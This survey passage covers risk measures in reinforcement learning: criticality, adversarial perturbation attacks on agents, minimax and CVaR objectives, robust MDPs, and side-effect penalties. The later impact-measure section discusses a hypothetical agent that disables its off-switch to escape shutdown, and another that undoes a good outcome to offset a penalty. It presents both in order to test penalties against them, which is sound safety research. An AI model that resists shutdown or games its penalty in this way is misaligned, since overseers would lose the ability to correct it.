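Grushin and colleagues rejected forcing the worst action, though it would seem a more natural way to measure a worst case. The test would have to rely on the agent's own estimates to choose that action, and those estimates may be wrong. If the agent rated a harmless action as the worst, the test would understate the danger. The researchers also considered comparing the agent with an optimal policy instead of its own, but finding one may be intractable.

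Another option was to measure how much outcomes vary across actions. Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, had defined criticality this way, as a number from 0 to 1 proportional to the variance of the optimal action values. To speed up learning, a human trainer supplies the number, which sets how far ahead the learning algorithm looks when it updates its estimates. In a simple shooting game, their agent reached an average score of zero after about 100 episodes, whereas ordinary Q-learning took about 1,400.

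Grushin and colleagues object that variance can rank dangers in the wrong order. Suppose the policy's action is worth 100 and the other 20 actions are each worth −100. A random action is then worth about 190 less than the policy's action on average, and the variance is about 1,814. If the 21 actions are instead worth −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action is worth only 100 less on average, but the variance is about 3,667.

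Spielberg and Azaria raised a difficulty that also applies to random actions. An empty, straight road seems uncritical, yet a driver who suddenly turned the wheel would hit a wall. They suggested giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps by taking the agent's current behaviour into account. Uniform random actions give every action equal weight, so they count mistakes that a competent agent might never make. By contrast, *CARL* counts only actions that the agent's own policy might pick, so for an agent that always walks, every state on the bridge has a criticality of zero. This suits its purpose of concentrating training on the choices that make a difference to the current agent. It outperformed a standard training method while updating the policy on 72% fewer actions.

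### An average over mistakes

True criticality averages over the mistakes an agent could make, so it does not measure the worst case. At the fork, the most harmful pair of actions is to step onto the bridge and jump. This reduces the agent's reward by 16.2, nearly four times the average reduction of 4.15 from two random actions.

The difference can become very large as $n$ grows. Suppose a car moves one unit left or right at each step, and reaching a drop 16 units to the left carries a penalty of 10,000. Sixteen random moves reach the drop with a probability of 1 in 65,536, so the true criticality for $n = 16$ is only about 0.15. A steering fault that always pulls left incurs the full penalty. Errors from a faulty sensor or a misread situation also tend to repeat, so they are less likely to cancel out than random errors.

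An adversary would choose the errors deliberately. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes an attacker that looks several steps ahead and picks the sequence of changes to the agent's actions that minimises the agent's reward, within a budget. *BadWAM* (2026) compares random and optimised disturbances, though to the agent's observations rather than its actions. Under the same size limit, the optimised disturbances consistently did more damage.

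One can also replay an agent's real mistakes. *PivotOPD* (2026) does this with 72 pivotal mistakes in ALFWorld, a collection of simulated household tasks, and lets different policies continue from each. A policy that had learned to recover did so about nine times as often as the base model. The harm from a mistake therefore depends heavily on the policy that continues from it, and a safety margin computed for one version of an agent may be wrong for the next.

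*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) discusses two methods, StateMask and RICE, that reverse the procedure. They train an additional network to force random actions in selected states while keeping the return roughly unchanged, and treat those states as uncritical. According to the paper, this works only once the policy is well developed. *RL-STPA* (2026) includes disturbance tests in a wider engineering hazard analysis. These tests revealed failures of obstacle avoidance in wind, but the method offers no formal guarantee.

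Estimating true criticality requires a simulator that can return to the same moment many times. A simulator that cannot save its state can still do this if the environment is deterministic, because the experimenter can replay the episode from the start. If the environment is random but the state can be saved, the experimenter must also average the undisturbed return over repeated runs. If the environment is random and the state cannot be saved, the method cannot produce an estimate, so it cannot be used on a real truck on a real road. Grushin and colleagues leave open how accurate the margins remain when an agent moves from a simulator to the real world.

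## Worst outcomes of chance, from minimax to tail risk at every step

The value gap and criticality both vary the agent's actions and average over chance. One can instead hold the actions fixed and vary the chance outcomes. The oldest such method in reinforcement learning is the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst possible return. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) gave algorithms for it, including one that learns from experience.

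### Minimax and Q̂-learning

Heger's learning rule, Q̂-learning, is a counterpart of Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values. Q-learning moves its estimate a little way towards each new sample, so the estimate settles near an average. Q̂-learning keeps the lowest sample. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes the update for rewards as

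$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\big\{Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big\}.$$

The second term is the backed-up value, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The rule can only lower an estimate, so every estimate must start at or above the highest possible return.

In the bridge example, suppose the estimates start at 10 and the agent has already tried jumping (−10) and the road (6). Crossings without a slip leave the estimates unchanged. The first slip on the second half of the bridge lowers the estimated value of walking there to −10, and after up to two more trips onto the bridge, the estimate for choosing the bridge at the fork also falls to −10. From then on the agent takes the road, which is the correct minimax choice because the worst crossing returns −10 and the road always returns 6.

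Minimax would still choose the road over the bridge if the chance of a slip were one in a billion, even if the road were worth only −9. Coraluppi and Marcus observe in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* that, under minimax, all that matters about the probability of a course of events is whether it is zero.

Learning adds two problems. Q̂-learning can be too pessimistic about outcomes it has recorded, because its estimates never rise. If a faulty sensor once records a return of −100 for the road, the estimate falls to −100 and stays there, so the agent crosses the bridge from then on because the bridge's estimate of −10 is higher. Q̂-learning can also be too optimistic about disasters that are possible but have not happened yet. If the chance of a slip is 1 in 1,000 on each half of the bridge, 100 crossings contain no slip with probability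 $0.999^{200}$, or 0.82, and the bridge still has an estimate of 10. About 1,500 crossings are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip.

Tosatto calls the method too pessimistic, and Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". Their own method transforms the temporal difference, which is the gap between the current estimate and the backed-up value, so that disappointments can count for more than pleasant surprises. Tosatto also describes a milder rule by Gaskett from 2003. It replaces the value of the best next action with

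$$(1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which equals the best action value minus $\beta$ times the value gap. Although Gaskett meant it to soften minimax, this rule guards against a different danger, namely that the agent will take its own worst action with probability $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bridge is worth 3.12, exactly as it was for the agent that jumps by mistake one time in ten.

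Coraluppi and Marcus connect minimax with the average through the objective

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log E\big[e^{\theta C}\big],$$

where $C$ is the total cost. For small $\theta$ this is roughly the expected cost plus $\theta/2$ times the variance, and as $\theta$ grows it approaches the worst possible cost. On the bridge, a $\theta$ of about 0.006 is already enough to make the road preferable. They show that intermediate values of $\theta$ do not in general trade off the average against the worst case effectively, and propose minimising expected cost subject to an explicit limit on the worst cost. With such a limit the designer at least knows what has been ruled out. But the limit is still blind to probability, so any limit that excludes a fall excludes the bridge, however small the chance of a slip.

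### Static and nested CVaR

CVaR does take probability into account, because it averages the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. In a task with several steps there are two ways to apply it. Static tail risk is the CVaR of the return of the whole episode. Nested tail risk applies CVaR again at every step, to the value of what follows:

$$Q_\alpha(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R + \gamma V_\alpha(S')\big], \qquad V_\alpha(s) = Q_\alpha(s,\pi(s)).$$

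Here $R$ and $S'$ are the random reward and next state, and $\pi$ is a policy that picks one action in each state. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary Bellman equation, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it becomes minimax.

Take the bridge at $\alpha = 0.5$ with an agent that always walks. For static CVaR, the worst half of the episodes consists of the 19% that end in the river and another 31% that succeed:

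$$\frac{0.19 \times (-10) + 0.31 \times 10}{0.5} = 2.4.$$

For nested CVaR, one starts at the second half, where the worst half of the outcomes is 0.1 of −10 and 0.4 of 10. That gives a value of 6. On the first half, a success is now worth 6, so the result is

$$\frac{0.1 \times (-10) + 0.4 \times 6}{0.5} = 2.8.$$

If each of ten steps adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, the worst half of the totals has a mean of −2.46. The nested calculation instead takes the worst half of the outcomes at each step, which is always a loss of 1, so its total is −10.

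| | Expected return | Static CVaR at 0.5 | Nested CVaR at 0.5 | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the bridge | 6.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | −10 |
| Ten fair steps of +1 or −1 | 0 | −2.46 | −10 | −10 |

Nested CVaR is thus slightly more lenient than static CVaR in one case and much harsher in the other. The imaginary adversary from the first section, who may multiply probabilities by up to $1/\alpha$, shows why. At $\alpha = 0.5$, nested CVaR lets the adversary double the probability of a bad outcome at every step. Over ten coin tosses, this raises the probability of ten straight losses from 1 in 1,024 to 1. Static CVaR lets the adversary at most double the probability of any complete episode.

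On the bridge, the static adversary can make a fall more likely than the nested adversary can. It raises the probability of falling on the first half from 0.1 to 0.2, and that of falling on the second from 0.09 to 0.18. Only 80% of its episodes reach the second half, so the chance of falling once there is 0.18/0.8, or 0.225. The nested adversary can only double the chance of falling on each half, from 0.1 to 0.2.

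Moghimi and Ku (2025) argue in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* that nested measures can produce overly conservative policies because the risk level stays fixed at every step. The coin tosses show this, and the problem gets worse as the steps get shorter. If a controller divides the same random movement into $N$ tosses of size $\sqrt{10/N}$, the standard deviation of the total stays at about 3.2 and static CVaR at about −2.5, but nested CVaR is $-\sqrt{10N}$, which falls from −10 with 10 tosses to −100 with 1,000. Making a robot decide a hundred times as often therefore makes it look ten times as risky, unless $\alpha$ rises as the steps shorten.

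The objection that the nested measure is too conservative does not always hold. At $\alpha = 0.15$, a fairly severe setting, crossing the bridge has a static value of −10 and a nested value of −7.8. The conservatism comes from many small independent risks in a row, so a task with one or two serious hazards may not show it.

### Time consistency

The main argument for nested measures is that an agent using one never makes a plan it would later reject. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, define this property, time consistency, for costs. If two plans cost the same today, and tomorrow the first will look no riskier than the second whatever has happened by then, the measure must assign the first no more risk today. Ruszczyński proved in earlier work that, under mild conditions, any time-consistent measure must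 take the nested form. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, test for time consistency informally by asking whether new information can change the agent's mind about which of two prospects is riskier.

Static CVaR fails this test. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) contains a small problem that can illustrate the failure, though it was built for another purpose. A fair coin puts the agent in state A or state B. In B it receives 10. In A it can decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept and receive 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

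Let $\alpha$ be 0.7. Before the toss, accepting has a static CVaR of

$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.5 \times 10}{0.7} = -7.1,$$

while declining has one of 2.9, so the agent plans to decline. Then the coin puts it in A. The CVaR of the gamble from there is

$$\frac{0.4 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 100}{0.7} = 14.3,$$

which is better than 0, and the agent accepts. Before the toss, none of the 100s fell within the worst 70% of outcomes. After it, they make up three-sevenths of that worst share.

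A nested agent has no such conflict. It values A at 14.3 and B at 10, which gives 11.2 before the toss. It plans to gamble and does so. But the worst 70% of episodes under this plan average −7.1, while another available plan averages 2.9 over its worst 70%. Applying the measure at each step therefore leads to the more reckless choice here. Time consistency guarantees that the agent will follow its plan, but not that the plan is cautious.

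Static CVaR suits a designer who wants to limit losses over complete episodes, because it measures them directly, but the designer must then stop the agent from reconsidering its policy partway through an episode. Optimizing static CVaR also takes more computation, because the best policy may depend on the history as well as the current state. A nested measure has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the time left, and ordinary backward calculation finds it. Rojas and Lee concede that nested values are hard to interpret. A nested value of 11.2 is not the average of any identifiable share of episodes.

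Some widely used methods are not guaranteed to optimise either static or nested CVaR. Moghimi and Ku point out that many programs that learn the whole distribution of returns choose each action by the CVaR of the return from that point on. This resembles nesting, but the programs never feed the risk-adjusted values back into the earlier steps. Their estimates can be too optimistic or too conservative.

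Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, recall that the expectation and the worst case are the only static measures that can be composed from one-step measures that are coherent (defined below) and depend only on the distribution of outcomes. This is why the mean and minimax give the same result whether one applies them once or at every step, and CVaR does not.

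Shapiro and Li also show that whether a policy is time consistent depends on the one-step measures used. Given a policy that no other policy beats uniformly, they construct one-step measures that make it time consistent, by considering only events in which it does no worse than the alternatives. This weakens the objection to static objectives. It also makes time consistency less of a reason to recommend a policy, since one can construct the measures to fit a policy chosen in advance.

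### Learning to avoid rare bad states

So far the probabilities have been known. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied how fast an agent can learn to maximise nested CVaR, which they call iterated CVaR, when it must discover the probabilities itself. Their motivating example is an unmanned helicopter with a small chance of sensing or control failure at each moment. They consider static CVaR adequate for finance, where a bad outcome costs money, and recommend iterated CVaR where a bad state would be fatal. The bridge and gamble examples show that this division is at most a tendency.

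They measure learning by regret, which is the nested CVaR of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent used, added up over $K$ episodes. Their algorithm estimates the CVaR of each action from the transitions seen so far and adds a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{H}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $n(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried the action in that state. The bonus draws the agent to actions it has seldom tried, and it grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, because a small tail contains few samples. With high probability the regret is at most of order

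$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{\min}}},\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}}\right\}\cdot \frac{HS\sqrt{KHA}}{\alpha},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The quantity $w_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step.

Regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero, and the first factor determines how long that takes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a state matters in proportion to how often the agent visits it, but under nested CVaR a rarely visited state can dominate the value of the whole task. The agent then has to learn about that state from a handful of visits. The nested adversary can multiply the probability of reaching a state by at most $1/\alpha^{H-1}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps, the square root of this term is about 31,600. If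 the rarest reachable state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the other term is 100, and the smaller of the two applies. A factor of 100 in the regret still means that the agent needs 10,000 times as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall.

Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor in general. Their example is a chain of states in which the agent moves to the next state with a small probability $\mu$ and otherwise leaves the chain, usually for a state with good rewards. The choice of action matters only in the last state. With $\mu = 0.1$ and five states in the chain, the agent reaches the last state once in 10,000 episodes. Yet the nested value depends mainly on what the agent does there, because the worst share of outcomes at every earlier step leads down the chain.

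As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the bounds above become infinite. Du and colleagues treat this limit separately under the name Worst Path RL, in which the agent maximises its minimum possible return. This is minimax again, but it is easier to learn in one respect, because the agent needs to know only which states can follow which, not the exact probabilities. Their algorithm, MaxWP, values each action by its reward plus the lowest value among the next states it has seen. These estimates can be wrong only by being too high. When one is too high, the agent keeps choosing that action until it reaches the bad next state and corrects the estimate.

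The resulting regret bound does not grow with the number of episodes, but it contains 1 divided by the smallest transition probability. On a bridge with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip on each half, the agent crosses about 500 times on average before its first fall, and by the minimax standard each of those crossings is a mistake that adds 16 to the regret. The agent has to fall off the bridge to learn that it is dangerous. The bounds for iterated CVaR have the same limitation, because regret measures lost value, not crashes. Both algorithms are better suited to a simulator than to the helicopter that motivated the work.

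Du and colleagues leave open the problem of identifying the best minimax policy and then stopping. They could not construct confidence intervals for a minimum, because a very unlikely next state is hard to distinguish from an impossible one.

### Risk as a worst case over models

The equivalence between CVaR and an adversary, which the first section introduced, extends to a large family of risk measures called coherent measures. Each of them equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability models. A coherent measure satisfies four conditions, which for costs are as follows.

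- Monotonicity: if one prospect costs no more than another in every outcome, its risk is no higher.
- Translation: adding a fixed cost to every outcome adds that amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Convexity: the risk of a mixture of two prospects is at most the same mixture of their risks.

The equivalence follows from the geometry of convex functions. A convex function equals, at each point, the highest of the flat surfaces that touch it from below. Positive homogeneity allows only surfaces that pass through the origin, so each one is a weighted sum of the costs. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative and translation makes them add up to 1, so they are probabilities. The risk is therefore the largest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution within the adversary's limit of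 $1/\alpha$.

Research on uncertain models arrived at similar equations from the other side. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer plans for the least favourable model, as in the first section, and specifies a separate set of transition probabilities for each state and action. Tosatto gives the resulting Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in P(s,a)} E_{s' \sim p}[V(s')] \Big\}.$$

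Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed this approach in 2005. If $P(s,a)$ is the CVaR set just described, the equation is the recursion for nested CVaR. Osogami showed in 2012 that equivalences of this kind hold for a range of nested measures. A risk-averse designer who knows the probabilities can therefore use the same program as a risk-neutral designer who distrusts them.

The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice of model for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. This assumption makes it possible to solve the problem backwards one step at a time, but it is often false because a single cause can affect many states at once.

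Suppose that exactly one half of the bridge is icy, with a slip probability of 0.18, and the other half is safe, but nobody knows which half is icy. Either way, a crossing succeeds with probability 0.82 and has an expected return of 6.4, so the bridge is better than the road. A rectangular set lets the adversary put ice on both halves, which lowers the probability of success to 0.67 and the value to about 3.4. The robust agent therefore takes the road, even though both halves cannot be icy at once.

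The ten coin tosses show the same effect. The nested adversary gets a fresh allowance at every toss, which makes its uncertainty set rectangular, while the static adversary has one allowance for the whole episode. A fresh allowance at each step is appropriate if the hazards at different steps could all be worse than estimated, but it overstates the danger if the errors have a common limit.

### A flaw in methods for static CVaR

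Since static CVaR lacks a simple recursion, researchers looked for a way to restore one by letting the risk level change along the way. For a fixed policy this works. Let $p_s$ be the probability of reaching state $s$ at the next step. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[G] = \min_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha \zeta_s / p_s}[G \mid s],$$

where the adversary chooses new probabilities $\zeta_s$, none larger than $p_s/\alpha$. On the bridge at $\alpha = 0.5$, it raises the probability of falling on the first half to 0.2 and leaves 0.8 for reaching the second. The risk level there becomes 0.5 × 0.8/0.9, or 0.444, at which the second half is worth 5.5. The total is 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × (−10), which is 2.4, as before.

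Moghimi and Ku describe how an agent with a static objective becomes more cautious after a favourable event, because the event has used up less of the allowance for bad outcomes. The change from 0.5 to 0.444 is an example.

In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned this formula into an algorithm for finding the best policy. They had the agent choose the best action separately for each state and risk level, inside the minimum. Others adopted the method, including in work on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues used the gamble described above to show that the method is wrong.

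At $\alpha = 0.5$, a policy that accepts the gamble has a static CVaR of −14, and one that declines has a CVaR of 0. The best achievable value is therefore 0. In this problem, the risk level in state A equals the weight $\zeta$ that the adversary puts on A. Against an agent that declines, the adversary would put all its weight on A. Against one that accepts, it would put 0.4 there. The algorithm, however, lets the agent see the weight before choosing. When the weight is high, the risk level is lenient and the agent accepts. When it is low, the agent declines. The adversary can then do no better than a weight of 0.6, and the algorithm reports a value of

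$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4.$$

No policy achieves this, because a real agent must choose an action without seeing any $\zeta$. In general, letting the agent choose after the adversary can only raise the value, so the error makes policies look safer than they are. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. Earlier papers assumed the order of the two choices made no difference.

Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. For the same reason, the mistake does not affect the equivalence between CVaR and modelling errors described in the first section. A similar decomposition for value at risk does find optimal policies, because the risk levels and the action are both chosen by maximising, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. A decomposition for another measure, entropic value at risk, fails even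 for a fixed policy.

An older method for static CVaR also survives. It uses the identity

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[G] = \max_z \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[\max(z - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $z$, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below $z$, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem once the state includes the reward collected so far. One then searches over $z$. On the bridge at $\alpha = 0.5$, the best threshold is 10, and the formula gives 10 − 2 × 0.19 × 20, or 2.4. Including the collected reward enlarges the state space, which was the reason for seeking a shortcut.

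### Spectral, Markov and ergodic measures

Moghimi and Ku build on the same idea. They optimise static spectral risk measures, which weight every quantile of the return instead of ignoring all those above a cutoff:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,\phi(u)\,du.$$

Here $q(u)$ is the return below which a share $u$ of outcomes lies. The weight $\phi(u)$ never increases with $u$, so worse outcomes count at least as much as better ones. CVaR is the special case in which the weight drops to zero at $\alpha$. It gives two policies with equally bad tails the same score even if one does far better the rest of the time, which makes an agent indifferent to success. An equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.5 avoids this and gives the bridge a value of 4.3.

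Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy for a fixed function of the return and updating that function from the distribution of returns the policy produces. They prove that the algorithm converges for finite problems and report better results than earlier risk-sensitive methods, both when the agent learns by acting and when it learns from a fixed set of recorded data.

Ruszczyński and Zhang keep the nested form and address the difficulty of estimating risk from samples. The CVaR of the next state's value is not a plain average, and in general a single observed transition does not give an unbiased estimate of a coherent risk. The threshold identity provides a workaround for CVaR, but most other measures have none. Ruszczyński and Zhang therefore define a measure that can be sampled. The program draws $N$ possible next states and applies a simple risk measure to that batch, for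 instance by taking the worst of them. The average result over all such batches is itself a coherent measure.

With $N = 2$, each half of the bridge counts as a success only if two independent attempts both succeed, so the chance of disaster on each half rises from 0.1 to 0.19. The value of crossing is then 3.12, which is less than the value of taking the road. This measure is less pessimistic than minimax and still easy to estimate, but the program has to observe several results of the same action in the same state, which normally requires a simulator.

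Their regret bound grows with $N^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For $N = 2$ and ten steps, this factor is 512. They note that the exponential dependence on the horizon cannot be removed in general, because earlier work proved a matching limit for the exponential objective. Some measures have a smaller base, such as one that adds a fraction $\kappa$ of the average excess above the mean, whose base is at most $1+\kappa$ however large the batch is. Together with the results of Du and colleagues, this suggests that a long task is hard to learn under a nested measure because the adversary's allowances multiply, which is also why its value can be so conservative.

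CVaR is also sensitive to bad data, though less so than Q̂-learning. Shapiro and Li show that an arbitrarily small contamination of the distribution can move CVaR, and a broad class of coherent measures, by any amount. Suppose the road always returns 6, but one record in 1,000 wrongly shows −1,000. The mean falls to about 5 and CVaR at level 0.1 falls to about −4.1, while value at risk stays at 6. Unlike Q̂-learning, CVaR recovers as correct records accumulate. Some researchers consider the sensitivity an advantage, because a measure of disasters should respond to rare large losses. A false record and a real catastrophe look the same in the data, so the data alone cannot show whether the sensitivity is an advantage in a given case.

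Rojas and Lee reject both static and nested measures for agents that never stop learning. A static measure needs an end point, since the agent would otherwise need unlimited memory, but then nothing after that point can affect the assessment. They also argue that the time consistency of nested measures prevents new observations from changing which prospects look riskier. This second argument is doubtful, because time consistency restricts how assessments at different times fit together under a given model, and an agent using a nested measure can still revise that model when new data arrive.

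Their alternative, an ergodic risk measure, uses only a recent window of experience. In the version they test, the agent maximises the long-run average of the CVaR of its reward at each step. It chooses between two "worlds" with different reward distributions. In an experiment with 50 runs, the agent moved from one world to the other when they changed its risk level from neutral to averse. In a second experiment, with 10 runs, it switched to the better world as the distributions changed.

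This objective measures the risk of single rewards, so it does not account for small losses that add up to a large one. The theory for finding good policies also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This is reasonable for an agent that switches between two worlds, but it rules out a fall that the agent cannot come back from.

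## Impact compared with doing nothing

Every measure so far depends on the reward the designer wrote down, or on a list of bad states. If a robot is rewarded only for crossing a room, and one of two equally quick routes breaks a vase, the value gap between the routes is zero. Impact measures are meant to cover such omissions. They penalise an action by how much it changes what the agent could still do, compared with a baseline, usually doing nothing. If the agent preserves its options, a designer who later notices a mistake in the reward can still correct it.

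### Two penalties

Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looks at which states the agent can still get to. If a policy takes $N$ steps to go from state $x$ to state $y$, then

$$\mathrm{reach}(x,y) = \max_\pi E_\pi\big[\gamma_r^{N}\big].$$

This is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, states that take longer to reach count for less. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

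$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y} \max\{\mathrm{reach}(s',y) - \mathrm{reach}(s,y),\; 0\}.$$

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus $\beta\, d(s,s')$, where $s$ is the state after the action, $s'$ is the baseline state, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues show the effect of this in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer path leaves it movable. Neither path lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the simple penalty is the same for both and the agent takes the shortest. With relative reachability, it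 takes the longer one, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one. For each of these, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most it could earn under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$. The continuation policy is therefore one that pursues the auxiliary goal perfectly. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing and $\lambda$ for the penalty weight, the agent maximises

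$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator makes the penalty a share of what the agent could attain by waiting. The penalty is largest for an action that removes every option, as a catastrophe does, but finishing the task can also remove every option. In the paper's test environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so all the auxiliary values drop to zero and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. Since the goal is also worth 1, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes.

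### Standing still at the fork

Suppose the agent in the bridge example can also stand still, and has one auxiliary reward of 1 for reaching the far bank. Its chance of reaching the far bank is 0.81 if it enters the bridge and zero if it takes the road. If it stands still at the fork, the chance is also 0.81, because it can still cross afterwards. Without the denominator, the penalty is therefore 0.81 for the road and 0 for the bridge. At $\lambda = 1$, the road is worth 5.19 and the bridge still 6.2, so the penalty makes the road, which is the safe choice, less attractive.

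AUP measures the options lost by acting rather than doing nothing. The danger of a slip is present whether the agent acts or does nothing, so it cancels out in the comparison. The result also depends heavily on the auxiliary reward.

| Auxiliary reward of 1 for | Value of standing still | Penalty for the road | Penalty for the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the far bank | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
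| Reaching the end of the road | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finishing dry | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

With the last of these auxiliary rewards, the penalty for the bridge equals the probability of falling, and the agent takes the road once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.05. But a designer who thought of that auxiliary reward could have included it in the main reward.

Relative reachability compares the states that actually follow, so it penalizes the agent when a slip happens. If only reaching the far bank counts, the average penalty for a crossing is 0.162, still only a fifth of the penalty for the road.

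### Baselines and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines with a simple learning agent, trained for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds. They scored behaviour from 0 (undesirable) to 1 (desired). The agent never saw this score, but the researchers used it to choose the weight $\beta$. Their results therefore show that some weight works, but not that a designer could find it without such a score.

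The first baseline is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to interfere with the meal but creates another problem, called offsetting. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase deviates from it and adds a penalty at every step. With discounted relative reachability, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

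The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. Every penalty with this baseline did well in the sushi and vase tests.

However, this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is the difference of 1, although escaping shutdown is worth about 250 to the agent.

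The remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues replace the reachability of each state $y$ with its average along the rollout:

$$\mathrm{RV}_y(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, \mathrm{reach}(s_k, y),$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $s$. Stepwise relative reachability is the formula for $d$ with $\mathrm{RV}$ in place of $\mathrm{reach}$. The vase now breaks in one rollout and not in the other, so the agent pays for putting it on the belt. Turner's version compares the two rollouts at a single later time, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after that. Both need a model that can predict the consequences of inaction.

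Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five small gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards and $\lambda = 0.67$. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
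| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

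The off-switch test is the reason for penalising gains as well as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown can do more than one that accepts it, so a penalty for losses alone does not deter escape. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The experiment therefore supports those two choices, but not the use of goals instead of states. Surprisingly, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many.

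### Letting go of the wheel

Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. Because doing nothing would have ruined the car, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

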